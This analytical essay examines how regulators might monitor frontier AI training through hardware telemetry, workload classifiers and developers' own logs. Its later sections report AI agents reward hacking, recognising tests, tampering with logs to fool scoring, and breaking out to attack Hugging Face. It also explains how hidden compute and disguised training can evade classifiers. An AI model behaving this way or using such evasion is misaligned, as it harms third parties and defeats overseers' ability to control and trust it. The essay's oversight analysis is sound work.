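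OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from June 2026, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models, and companies would have to take part, but CAISI could not block a release. Policymakers would also have "ongoing visibility" into progress towards AI that improves itself, according to the summary that thezvi quotes. By this OpenAI means standards for independent technical assessments, not a data feed. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that government action should "facilitate monitoring and coordination" among developers, but does not define the monitoring.

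On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to shut down dangerous systems, as Jolyen reports in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. The next day the company published proposals about data centres. These cover electricity costs and non-disclosure agreements with local officials, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. They do not address the computing done inside the data centres.

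The proposal most relevant to monitoring came on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that all developers stop at common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

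perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers compute perplexity, or the error it comes from, throughout pretraining, so sending it to a regulator would take little work. The regulator would still have to make every company use the same test text, because perplexity depends on the text.

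OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adopts the idea and says the first limit should be passed only if monitoring of models improves. OpenAI has also decided to publish its own progress in perplexity. Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI asked for these figures to be sent to a government in real time.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would give officials more power, but at a later stage. It would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The approach is compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft before they carry passengers.

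### Could American law compel a feed?

No US statute mentions live data from AI training. The nearest power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect property, when necessary to carry out the act. Biden's order and the proposed quarterly rule both relied on this section.

Supporters of a feed can argue that these words are broad enough. Federal agencies have long used the section to survey industries that matter to national defence, and a model capable of serious cyberattacks plainly matters to national defence too. In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that it had used the act to compel reports from AI developers. No court appears to have ruled on whether the act allows this.

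The opposing argument is that an occasional survey is very different from a permanent connection, and that an act about defence production is a poor basis for general safety regulation. The Supreme Court has made it harder to stretch a statute in this way. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for regulation of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress also has to renew section 705 periodically. The maximum fine for refusing to comply is $10,000, though an executive could also face up to a year in prison.

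A close precedent is a federal rule that required charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry devices that transmitted their position at least hourly. An appeals court struck it down in *Mexican Gulf Fishing v. Department of Commerce* (2023) because the fisheries statute did not authorise the tracking and the government had not properly addressed objections about privacy and cost. An agency that used section 705 to require an AI feed would probably face the same two challenges.

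A new statute would be much safer. Offshore oil companies drill on seabed leased from the government, and the law requires them to admit inspectors and supply safety records. AI developers mostly train models in private data centres and hold no lease or licence from a safety regulator. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that Trump's June order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Congress would therefore have to create that kind of relationship between developers and a regulator.

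Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, they will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so united Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding Trump's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" might attract majorities that large, but he doesn't list a training feed.

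#### Searches and reports

Even with a statute, a feed would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. A court may rule differently depending on whether it considers the feed closer to a report or an inspection.

The US government has wide power to demand reports. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that require banks to report large cash transactions routinely, without suspicion of a crime. These precedents would comfortably cover a requirement to report total FLOP every month, and probably every day.

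Inspections are harder to justify, because officials normally need a warrant or must at least give the business a chance to object before a neutral judge. There is an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running a scrapyard for cars. AI development has very little history of federal regulation. The best argument for including it anyway comes from a mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Court observed that new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never qualify if only a long history counted. Congress would still have to limit what officials could collect and when, because *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires an inspection scheme to offer protections comparable to a warrant.

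Lower courts have split over data that businesses must collect or hand over continually:

- In 2016 an appeals court upheld a rule that trucks carry devices that automatically log driving hours. Trucking is closely regulated, and officials normally read the logs at an inspection.
- In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made home-rental platforms hand over data on their hosts every month.
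- In 2024 a federal judge in Maine dismissed a challenge to constant satellite tracking of lobster boats, another trade with a long history of regulation.

A developer would rely on the rental case and argue that officials were collecting everything in the hope of finding something. The government would answer that a cluster's power draw reveals nothing about anybody's private life, whereas the platforms held personal data on thousands of hosts. The government's answer seems stronger for a few technical readings, but it becomes weaker as the feed gets closer to the contents of the training data or the work of individual researchers. Congress could reduce the risk by giving a company one chance, before the feed begins, to contest the terms in front of a judge.

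#### Trade secrets

Training data and methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, but a company can't withhold them from a regulator just because they are secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to protect them. A company that submits data knowing the government may disclose it has a much weaker claim. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from release. A telemetry feed is therefore lawful in principle if the data stays inside the agency.

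Developers can reasonably object that compensation after a leak would not restore their lead over a competitor. A continuous record also reveals more than a quarterly report, because someone who could see every pause, restart and improvement in a rival's run might work out which methods had succeeded. OpenAI called even its perplexity record competitively sensitive, but published it anyway. Fist and colleagues think such fears are manageable for general measures of progress, which most leading companies probably understand already, but they accept that some breakthroughs should stay secret.

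## Measuring a run from outside: chips, power and network traffic

A regulator can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model, its training data or its code. The chips draw power, heat up and exchange data, and their operator already measures all of this. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider also has billing records. These data can show quite reliably that a large amount of computing is under way. Researchers have tested whether the data can also show that the computing is training, but only on small machines.

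### Counting FLOP from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

The peak is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's maximum speed, and utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the run achieves. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), and achieves 40% utilisation. It then performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, and the 10^26 FLOP in California's law after 29 days.

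For a declared cluster, a regulator can easily establish the number of chips and how long they ran. Utilisation is harder to establish because chips lose time waiting for data and repairs. Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" counter measures something different, the share of time in which a chip was running any program. It can read 100% while the chip achieves 40% of its peak speed, so a regulator who used that reading in the formula would overstate the run's computation by a factor of 2.5.

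The peak itself depends on the number format, since chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give the published peaks of Nvidia's older A100 chip. They run from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. Few people would make a mistake that large, but it is easy to confuse 16-bit with 8-bit training, which doubles the peak. The effect on the example is as follows:

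| Number format | Utilisation | Passes 10^25 FLOP after | Passes 10^26 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 3.9 days | 38.6 days |
| 16-bit | 40% | 2.9 days | 28.9 days |
| 16-bit | 50% | 2.3 days | 23.1 days |
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.4 days | 14.5 days |
| 8-bit | 50% | 1.2 days | 11.6 days |

A regulator who knew neither the format nor the exact utilisation could say only that the run crossed 10^26 between day 12 and day 39. That uncertainty matters a lot for a run close to a threshold but hardly at all for one that ends fifty times above it.

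Monitors also need to know which computation to count. The EU's total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Readings from one cluster will miss the computation used to generate synthetic data on another. They will also include work that contributed nothing to the final model, such as steps that the developer repeated after a crash.

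The European Commission's guidelines (2025) let companies use either the hardware method or an estimate from the model's design, such as 6 × N × D. Companies must keep a record of how they made the estimate, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Erben and colleagues see limitations in both methods and argue for standard ones. A regulator would do well to ask for both figures, because a company that wanted to understate its run would then have to misreport both its hardware and its model so that the totals matched.

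### Who holds the readings

The four main sources differ in who controls them and how quickly they change.

| Signal | Who holds it | How often it is available | What it implies | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters (utilisation, clock speed, temperature) | The cluster's operator | About once a second | Which chips are busy, and how hard they are working | What program they are running |
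| Electrical power | The operator for chips and racks; the utility for the whole site | From millions of times a second with a special probe to every 15 minutes or so at a site meter | That a large load is running | How many operations the power paid for |
| Interconnect traffic | The operator | Every few seconds to every few minutes | Which chips are working together | What they are working on |
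| Billing and allocation | The cloud provider | At booking, then as the customer uses the chips | The most FLOP the customer could have used | How the customer used the chips |

#### Chip counters

Clock speed is useful mainly for correcting the formula. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, an A100 moved between 1,275 and 1,410 megahertz under its automatic controls, and a chip at the lower speed can do about 10% fewer operations per second. Temperature lags power and depends on the cooling, so it adds little by itself. But a chip that runs hot while reporting that it is idle warrants investigation.

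Nvidia already offers a live feed of such data through its Fleet Intelligence service, which it describes as opt-in. A small program on the customer's machines streams telemetry to a cloud service, and the customer can follow power, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the health of the interconnect. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, for three recent generations of data-centre chips.

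A regulator could therefore collect chip readings with little new technology. However, Fleet Intelligence is for operators who want to keep their own chips working and have no reason to falsify the readings. A regulator could not assume the same of the operators it monitors. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues (2026) explore an alternative for cases where nobody can trust the chip's counters. They infer how busy a chip is from how long it takes to complete calculations and access its memory.

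#### Electrical power

At 700 watts each, 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, and perhaps 140 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. Rahman argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because power grid monitoring and satellite images will reveal it. The utility's meter is also attractive because the developer does not handle its readings. But the meter covers the whole site, which may be running dozens of jobs.

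Converting power into FLOP is much less reliable. Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each one takes, and P₀ is the power that the chip uses for everything else. The meter gives only P. On the A100, the total energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so a draw of 300 watts could mean 380 trillion operations per second or only 15 trillion. Most of the range comes from the number format, which alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied made a difference of nearly two, since a multiplication by zero switches fewer transistors.

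Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared computing could fit under a power reading that still looks honest. Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work that takes up a fraction h of the chip's capacity, and a verifier can confirm that this work ran. Hidden 8-bit work faces two limits, here as multiples of the chip's full 16-bit capacity:

- energy: 2.14h + 0.26;
- time: 2(1 − h).

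The energy limit exists because a declared 16-bit operation may use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An operator who does the declared work with less energy saves up to 1.09 picojoules per operation, enough for about two hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about P₀. The time limit is the idle part of the period, doubled because 8-bit work runs twice as fast.

The limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, a chip declared to be 42% busy could be doing more hidden operations than it could do running 16-bit arithmetic full time. That figure may not be achievable in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. With the strictest additional checks, including a rerun of the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. Power readings are much better for showing that a cluster is running than for deciding whether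 a run has passed a threshold.

#### Traffic between chips

Training usually involves several copies of the model, each learning from different data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) explains that each copy exchanges an amount of data roughly equal to its own size at each step. For Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 810 gigabytes.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, listed signs that would distinguish training from serving customers. In training, many chips show heavy traffic in the same repeating pattern, and little data enters or leaves the cluster. A model in public use runs on smaller groups of chips and sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, with less traffic at night. They presented these signs as early indicators and did not test them.

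Interconnect traffic shows a regulator which chips belong to the same run. If 100,000 chips are busy for 29 days, they may have trained one model with 10^26 FLOP or ten models with 10^25 each. Power and utilisation could look much the same in both cases, but only the single large model would reach California's threshold. However, detailed traffic data may also reveal how a developer divides its model across chips, which the developer would rather keep secret.

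#### Cloud providers' records

Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate the most FLOP a customer could have used. The 29-day run in the example takes 69 million chip-hours. Heim and Egan's example, 48,000 H100s for 60 days, takes the same number and would cost about $350 million at their assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. In 2023, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so the provider would know of a large run before it began.

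Heim and Egan suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. But the customer's bill does not show utilisation, so a cautious provider would have to assume 100%. On that assumption, the example run passes 10^26 after 11.6 days instead of 29.

Providers also record the machines a customer reserved, the traffic between them, the data going in and out, and the energy they use. Some record how hard each chip is working. Providers do not normally look at the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist propose a simple rule based on these records, with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, while exceeding any one makes it potential training, which officials might inspect.

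Seferis and Fist reason that a customer can add fake activity to disguise a job but cannot remove the computing that training needs. They accept more false alarms in return, because so few customers can afford frontier training. This may be too optimistic, as they suggest setting the first threshold at about 10^24 operations. At peak speed, 1,000 chips reach that in 12 days, so the rule would flag many ordinary businesses that serve models to the public. They have not tried the rule on real records.

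A more basic problem is that some developers own their data centres. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips, so a regulator has no independent provider's bill to compare with what the company reports.

### Telling training from serving customers

Workload classification means trying to tell from physical signals whether chips are training a model, running a finished one to answer requests (inference), or doing something else. It can work because inference only makes predictions, while training also calculates corrections and updates the model's weights. Training repeats these stages at short intervals, which produces a pattern in the chips' power use and traffic.

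In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tried this with ordinary chip counters. They took nine readings a second on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips each. The data covered 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. It correctly classified 98.2% of the runs that were not used to fit it. It identified 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

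The classifier was also at least 99% accurate on kinds of chip it had not been trained on, if nobody had disguised the work. Some disguises reduced its accuracy considerably. All the results assume that nobody has falsified the counter readings.

Because most computing is not training, even a false-positive rate of 3% can make most alarms false. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At these rates the classifier flags 99 of the 100, but also about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms are false. A frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the regulator can reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated readings instead of acting on one. But waiting doesn't help if a legitimate kind of work resembles training, because the classifier will keep making the same mistake.

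Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe instead of the chip's own counters to measure the electricity going into a single Nvidia H200, ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, though it had not seen the language models in the test before. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognise.

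The result did not carry over well to other people's recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new data from an H200. The version that had learned from examples of disguised training labelled all of the chip's prompt-reading as training. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, while writing the answer depends mostly on memory speed. The version without the disguised examples mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt-reading as training, but it missed one of the hidden training runs completely.

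Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the current during that work, and a program flags any later current that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on the H200. With a complete set of permitted recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the training, including training he disguised in five ways. He also ran the program continuously over a day of recordings in which 188 short episodes of training interrupted the permitted inference. It detected every episode, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

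That false-alarm figure comes mostly from an idle chip, which spent only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours answering requests. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip per day would be too many, because a cluster of 100,000 chips would then produce more than one every second. A regulator would have to combine the readings from many chips before raising an alarm.

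An alarm from Kimpson's program also shows only that the work was undeclared. That work could be a simulation or an honest mistake. When he recorded the permitted work on a single day, the program flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the program can learn, unnoticed, to accept training as permitted work.

The largest gap in this research is scale. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1-405B, and ran on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion weights, but on no more than eight chips. Large runs may well be easier to recognise, because the traffic between chips provides an additional signal. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of their disguised multi-chip training. But neither study tested conditions like those at a site with 100,000 chips, where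 hardware fails, runs restart and several jobs share the building.

### A proposal to publish telemetry from public clusters

To test a classifier at full scale, researchers need recordings from large clusters whose operators say what the chips were doing. Frontier companies have such clusters but are unlikely to publish the recordings, and the runs that independent researchers can label themselves use only a few chips. A 2026 proposal would address this shortage with a shared observatory, to which publicly funded clusters around the world would contribute telemetry from their own AI work.

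The observatory would first use existing chip counters to try to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing. It could later add network taps, measurements of power and electromagnetic emissions, and cryptographic proofs. The suggested starting point is Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and is used to train an open model called Apertus. Since the model's weights and training data are already public, telemetry would reveal few secrets.

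The author concedes that the operator controls the counters. Software reports their readings, and an outsider cannot currently tell whether a reading is genuine, forged or replayed from an earlier run. The author also accepts that a voluntary scheme would attract the operators nobody is worried about, and that a company might cite its participation to argue against stricter checks.

These are serious weaknesses in an enforcement scheme, but they matter much less for research. The operators of a public cluster have little reason to forge its readings, and researchers could use the data to measure how often a classifier confuses training with inference in real workloads on thousands of chips. That would give regulators a false-alarm rate they could plan around, but they still wouldn't know how the classifier performs against a developer who wants to deceive it.

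### Compute as a guide to danger

The main objection to all these measurements is that the size of a run is a poor and worsening guide to how dangerous the model is. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most appropriate measure at present.

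One reason is that training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold.

Reinforcement learning makes the physical signals harder to interpret. The model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which produces chip sensor readings like those of inference, and only part of it updating the weights. If attempts took 80% of the computing, a classifier that labeled every chip correctly would still label four fifths of the cluster as not training. The experiments provide little evidence on this problem, because Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning among their kinds of training, and Kimpson's hidden training was fine-tuning.

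Inference can also add to what a model achieves. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each problem, or have thousands of copies do research inside the company, without a training run that a regulator could detect. Internal use may even look like training by Heim and Egan's signs, because the answers do not go to customers.

A developer may not need one large cluster. Newer methods let distant groups of chips train mostly independently, exchanging results only occasionally. Rahman's modelling suggests that a developer could use these methods to spread a large run over sites too small to stand out on the power grid, with some loss of efficiency. Seferis and Fist expected the regular exchanges between sites to reveal such a run, unless the parts could train almost independently. The experiments they knew of had reached only about a billion weights. Rahman cites a more recent example,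 Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion.

Hardware data shows that a large run exists, which a regulator needs to know before it can ask about anything else. So far, the leading companies have used better methods to train stronger models on more chips, rather than to save money by using smaller clusters, so frontier runs have kept growing. A regulator that watches the biggest clusters is therefore likely to find the runs that produce the most capable models, and can then ask for test results to judge how dangerous those models are.

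This reply is convincing for the leading companies but weaker for those that follow them. By Seferis and Fist's figures, a rival two years later could match the 29-day run in the example with about 11,000 chips instead of 100,000, drawing around 16 megawatts instead of 140. To find that cluster, the regulator would have to monitor many more sites, most of them used for harmless work.

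## Signals from the training process and the model

A developer knows far more about its own training run than an outsider could infer from power readings or network traffic. Its staff track the model's error, test saved copies of it and record what it does. Most of these readings show only whether training is working. Those relevant to danger come mainly from the model's behaviour. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how early such readings can reveal a problem.

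### What developers watch

The essay *OpenAI's Telemetry* proposes that regulators use data that AI companies already collect. It divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number, such as the model's current error. A log is a record of events, and a trace follows one task through its steps. The essay is mainly about products in public use, but the same division works for training. Metrics are small and easy to send, but most evidence of misbehaviour is in the much larger logs and traces.

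| Signal | What it measures | How often it is available | Does it bear on danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average prediction error | Every step | Very little |
| Gradient size | How large a correction the latest data calls for | Every step | No |
| Reward | Average score for attempts in reinforcement learning | Every update | Unclear, since a model can earn reward by cheating |
| Hardware faults | Failures of chips, cables and supporting services | As they happen | Rarely |
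| Checkpoint tests | What a saved copy of the model can do | Every few days or weeks | Yes |
| Action logs | Commands, tool use and network requests | Continuously | Yes |
| Written reasoning | What the model writes while it works on a task | Continuously | Yes, if the text reflects what the model is doing |
| Security alerts | Suspicious activity on the developer's systems | As it happens | Yes |

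The gradient is a list of corrections, one for each weight, and its size is √(g₁² + … + g_N²). A sudden jump in size can mean that a batch of data is corrupt, a chip is miscalculating or the model is learning too fast. Staff need to know quickly because an unstable run can waste days of computing, but a regulator would have little use for this measurement.

Hardware faults are common in large runs. Meta reported in 2024 that the 16,384-chip cluster training Llama 3.1-405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware, so if a regulator were notified of every interruption, most notices would report ordinary hardware failures. Occasionally a fault has a more worrying cause, as when OpenAI's agents crashed an internal service in July 2026.

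Reward is harder to interpret. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it. The scoring system rewarded the result, so training reinforced the cheating. On a chart of average reward, the cheating would look like progress. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the attack.

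### Why a smooth loss curve can hide new abilities

Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each correct token. It equals the logarithm of perplexity. In a healthy pretraining run, loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

The loss curve shows so little partly because it averages over every kind of text. If one token in 10,000 comes from material about breaking into computers, and the model's loss on those tokens halves from 1.8 to 0.9, the overall loss falls by 0.00009, which is too little to see on a chart.

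Another reason is that difficult tasks need many correct steps in a row. If an answer has k tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability p, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

p × p × … × p = p^k.

For an answer of 50 tokens, the numbers are as follows:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss on those tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
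| 0.95 | 0.051 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 61% |

The loss changes by less than 0.1 from the top row to the bottom, while the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, because real tasks tend to have several acceptable answers.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities result from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind, and that finer scores would show steady improvement. If so, developers should be able to forecast these abilities. That is only partly reassuring, because breaking into a computer is also all-or-nothing. A small improvement may take a model from completing nine of the ten necessary steps, which does no damage, to completing all ten.

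Developers have had some success forecasting the results of large training runs from smaller ones. In 2023, OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. Meta's forecast of Llama 3.1-405B's score on a set of school science questions was only slightly too low. Meta used small runs to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then used results from earlier models to convert that loss into a score.

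Other tests have been less encouraging. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reported in 2025 that performance on particular tasks followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they examined. Charlie Snell and colleagues had partly addressed the problem in 2024 by giving small models extra training on a task and observing when that began to help. In some cases this predicted an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a factor of four is about ten months of growth.

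These results all concern pretraining and mostly use standard tests with known answers. There seems to be much less public evidence on whether anyone can predict what a model will learn from reinforcement learning, which is increasingly the source of new abilities in hacking and long tasks. A regulator would therefore need test results as well as the loss.

### Why checkpoint tests are periodic

Companies' safety policies typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. During training, developers test checkpoints at intervals, which can be long. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. In a 100-day run with a steady rate of computing, the last four doublings come at about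 days 12, 25, 50 and 100. A developer that tested only at those points would do half of the run's computing between day 50 and day 100 without a test.

More frequent tests would shorten the gap, but they are expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which were still working days later. If a model can work on a task for days, testing that ability also takes days, and the checkpoint is out of date by the time the results arrive.

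A score also depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. For ExploitGym, OpenAI turned off the filters that block hacking in its products and let some agents reason for much longer than those products allow. A less thorough test of the same checkpoint could give a much lower score. Some of the tasks may also be faulty. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, so the highest score it is reasonable to expect is about 78%. A regulator who saw a score of 70% might think the model had a lot left to learn, when it was already close to the highest score the test was likely to give.

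Test conditions affect a model's behaviour as well as its ability. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A misbehaviour rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the set-up.

Finally, a model may recognise a test. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, the best model distinguished test transcripts from real use well above chance, though not as well as people did. OpenAI's agents have since acted on such guesses. During a training task in September 2026, an agent inferred that its question came from a published benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data from a stored copy of the web and searched it for the answer. The ExploitGym agents, which had read the test's published description,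 tried to tamper with their logs because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they got their answers. A model that behaves well in a test may likewise be responding to what it believes about the scoring.

### Watching what the model does

Monitoring the model's actions avoids some of these problems because it covers ordinary training as well as tests. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its system uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

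Monitoring needs several stages because there is so much output to check. If the models in a run produce a trillion tokens and the first detector wrongly flags one in a million, it will raise a million false alarms, far more than people could read. The later stages have to eliminate nearly all of these without eliminating the real alarms.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its publicly released model. It monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI says Astra must pass an alignment test (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before it is used more widely inside the company.

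Action logs can also show a trend during a run. After the July attack, OpenAI searched old records from one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. A regulator who received only a count of unauthorised messages would have missed this increase.

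This is probably the best evidence so far that training data can give early warning of dangerous behaviour. An important weakness is that OpenAI knew what to search for because the attack had already happened, and had used that knowledge to improve its detection of those behaviours. A live monitor would have had to recognise them before the attack.

#### Written reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning as they work, and this text can reveal why they act as they do. OpenAI says the agents in the July attack were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scoring system. METR also found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and gave reasons for joining it anyway. A log of commands alone would not have shown this reasoning.

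Reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so a regulator should avoid a feed that depends mainly on it. Commands and network requests are less informative, but they remain useful whatever the model writes about itself.

Sending all of this material to a regulator would be impractical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the company's search through "petabytes of agent activity logs". One petabyte takes more than nine days to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. A feed would have to carry counts, alerts and summaries, while the developer stored the full logs for anyone who needed to check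 them.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place during an evaluation, so a feed limited to training runs would have missed it. But the behaviour behind it had appeared in training runs since May. The main dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and are in Coordinated Universal Time. The "store" is an internal service where agents got software packages.

| Date | What happened | Kind of run | What recorded it, and who noticed |
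|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | One agent tries to reach the internet through the store and fails; another leaves a note there for other agents | Training | Files in the store; OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | Not stated | Network records; an internal team saw some of the activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store | Evaluation | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided the run could continue |
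| 4–5 July | The store fails, and staff discover the takeover | Evaluation | An alert after the failure; security staff shut the store down |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again | Evaluation | Records of the rebuilt store; OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Evaluation | Agent transcripts and Hugging Face's own systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | – | OpenAI does not yet know that its agents were responsible |
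| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | Evaluation | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03; staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | – | OpenAI's investigators |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | – | – |

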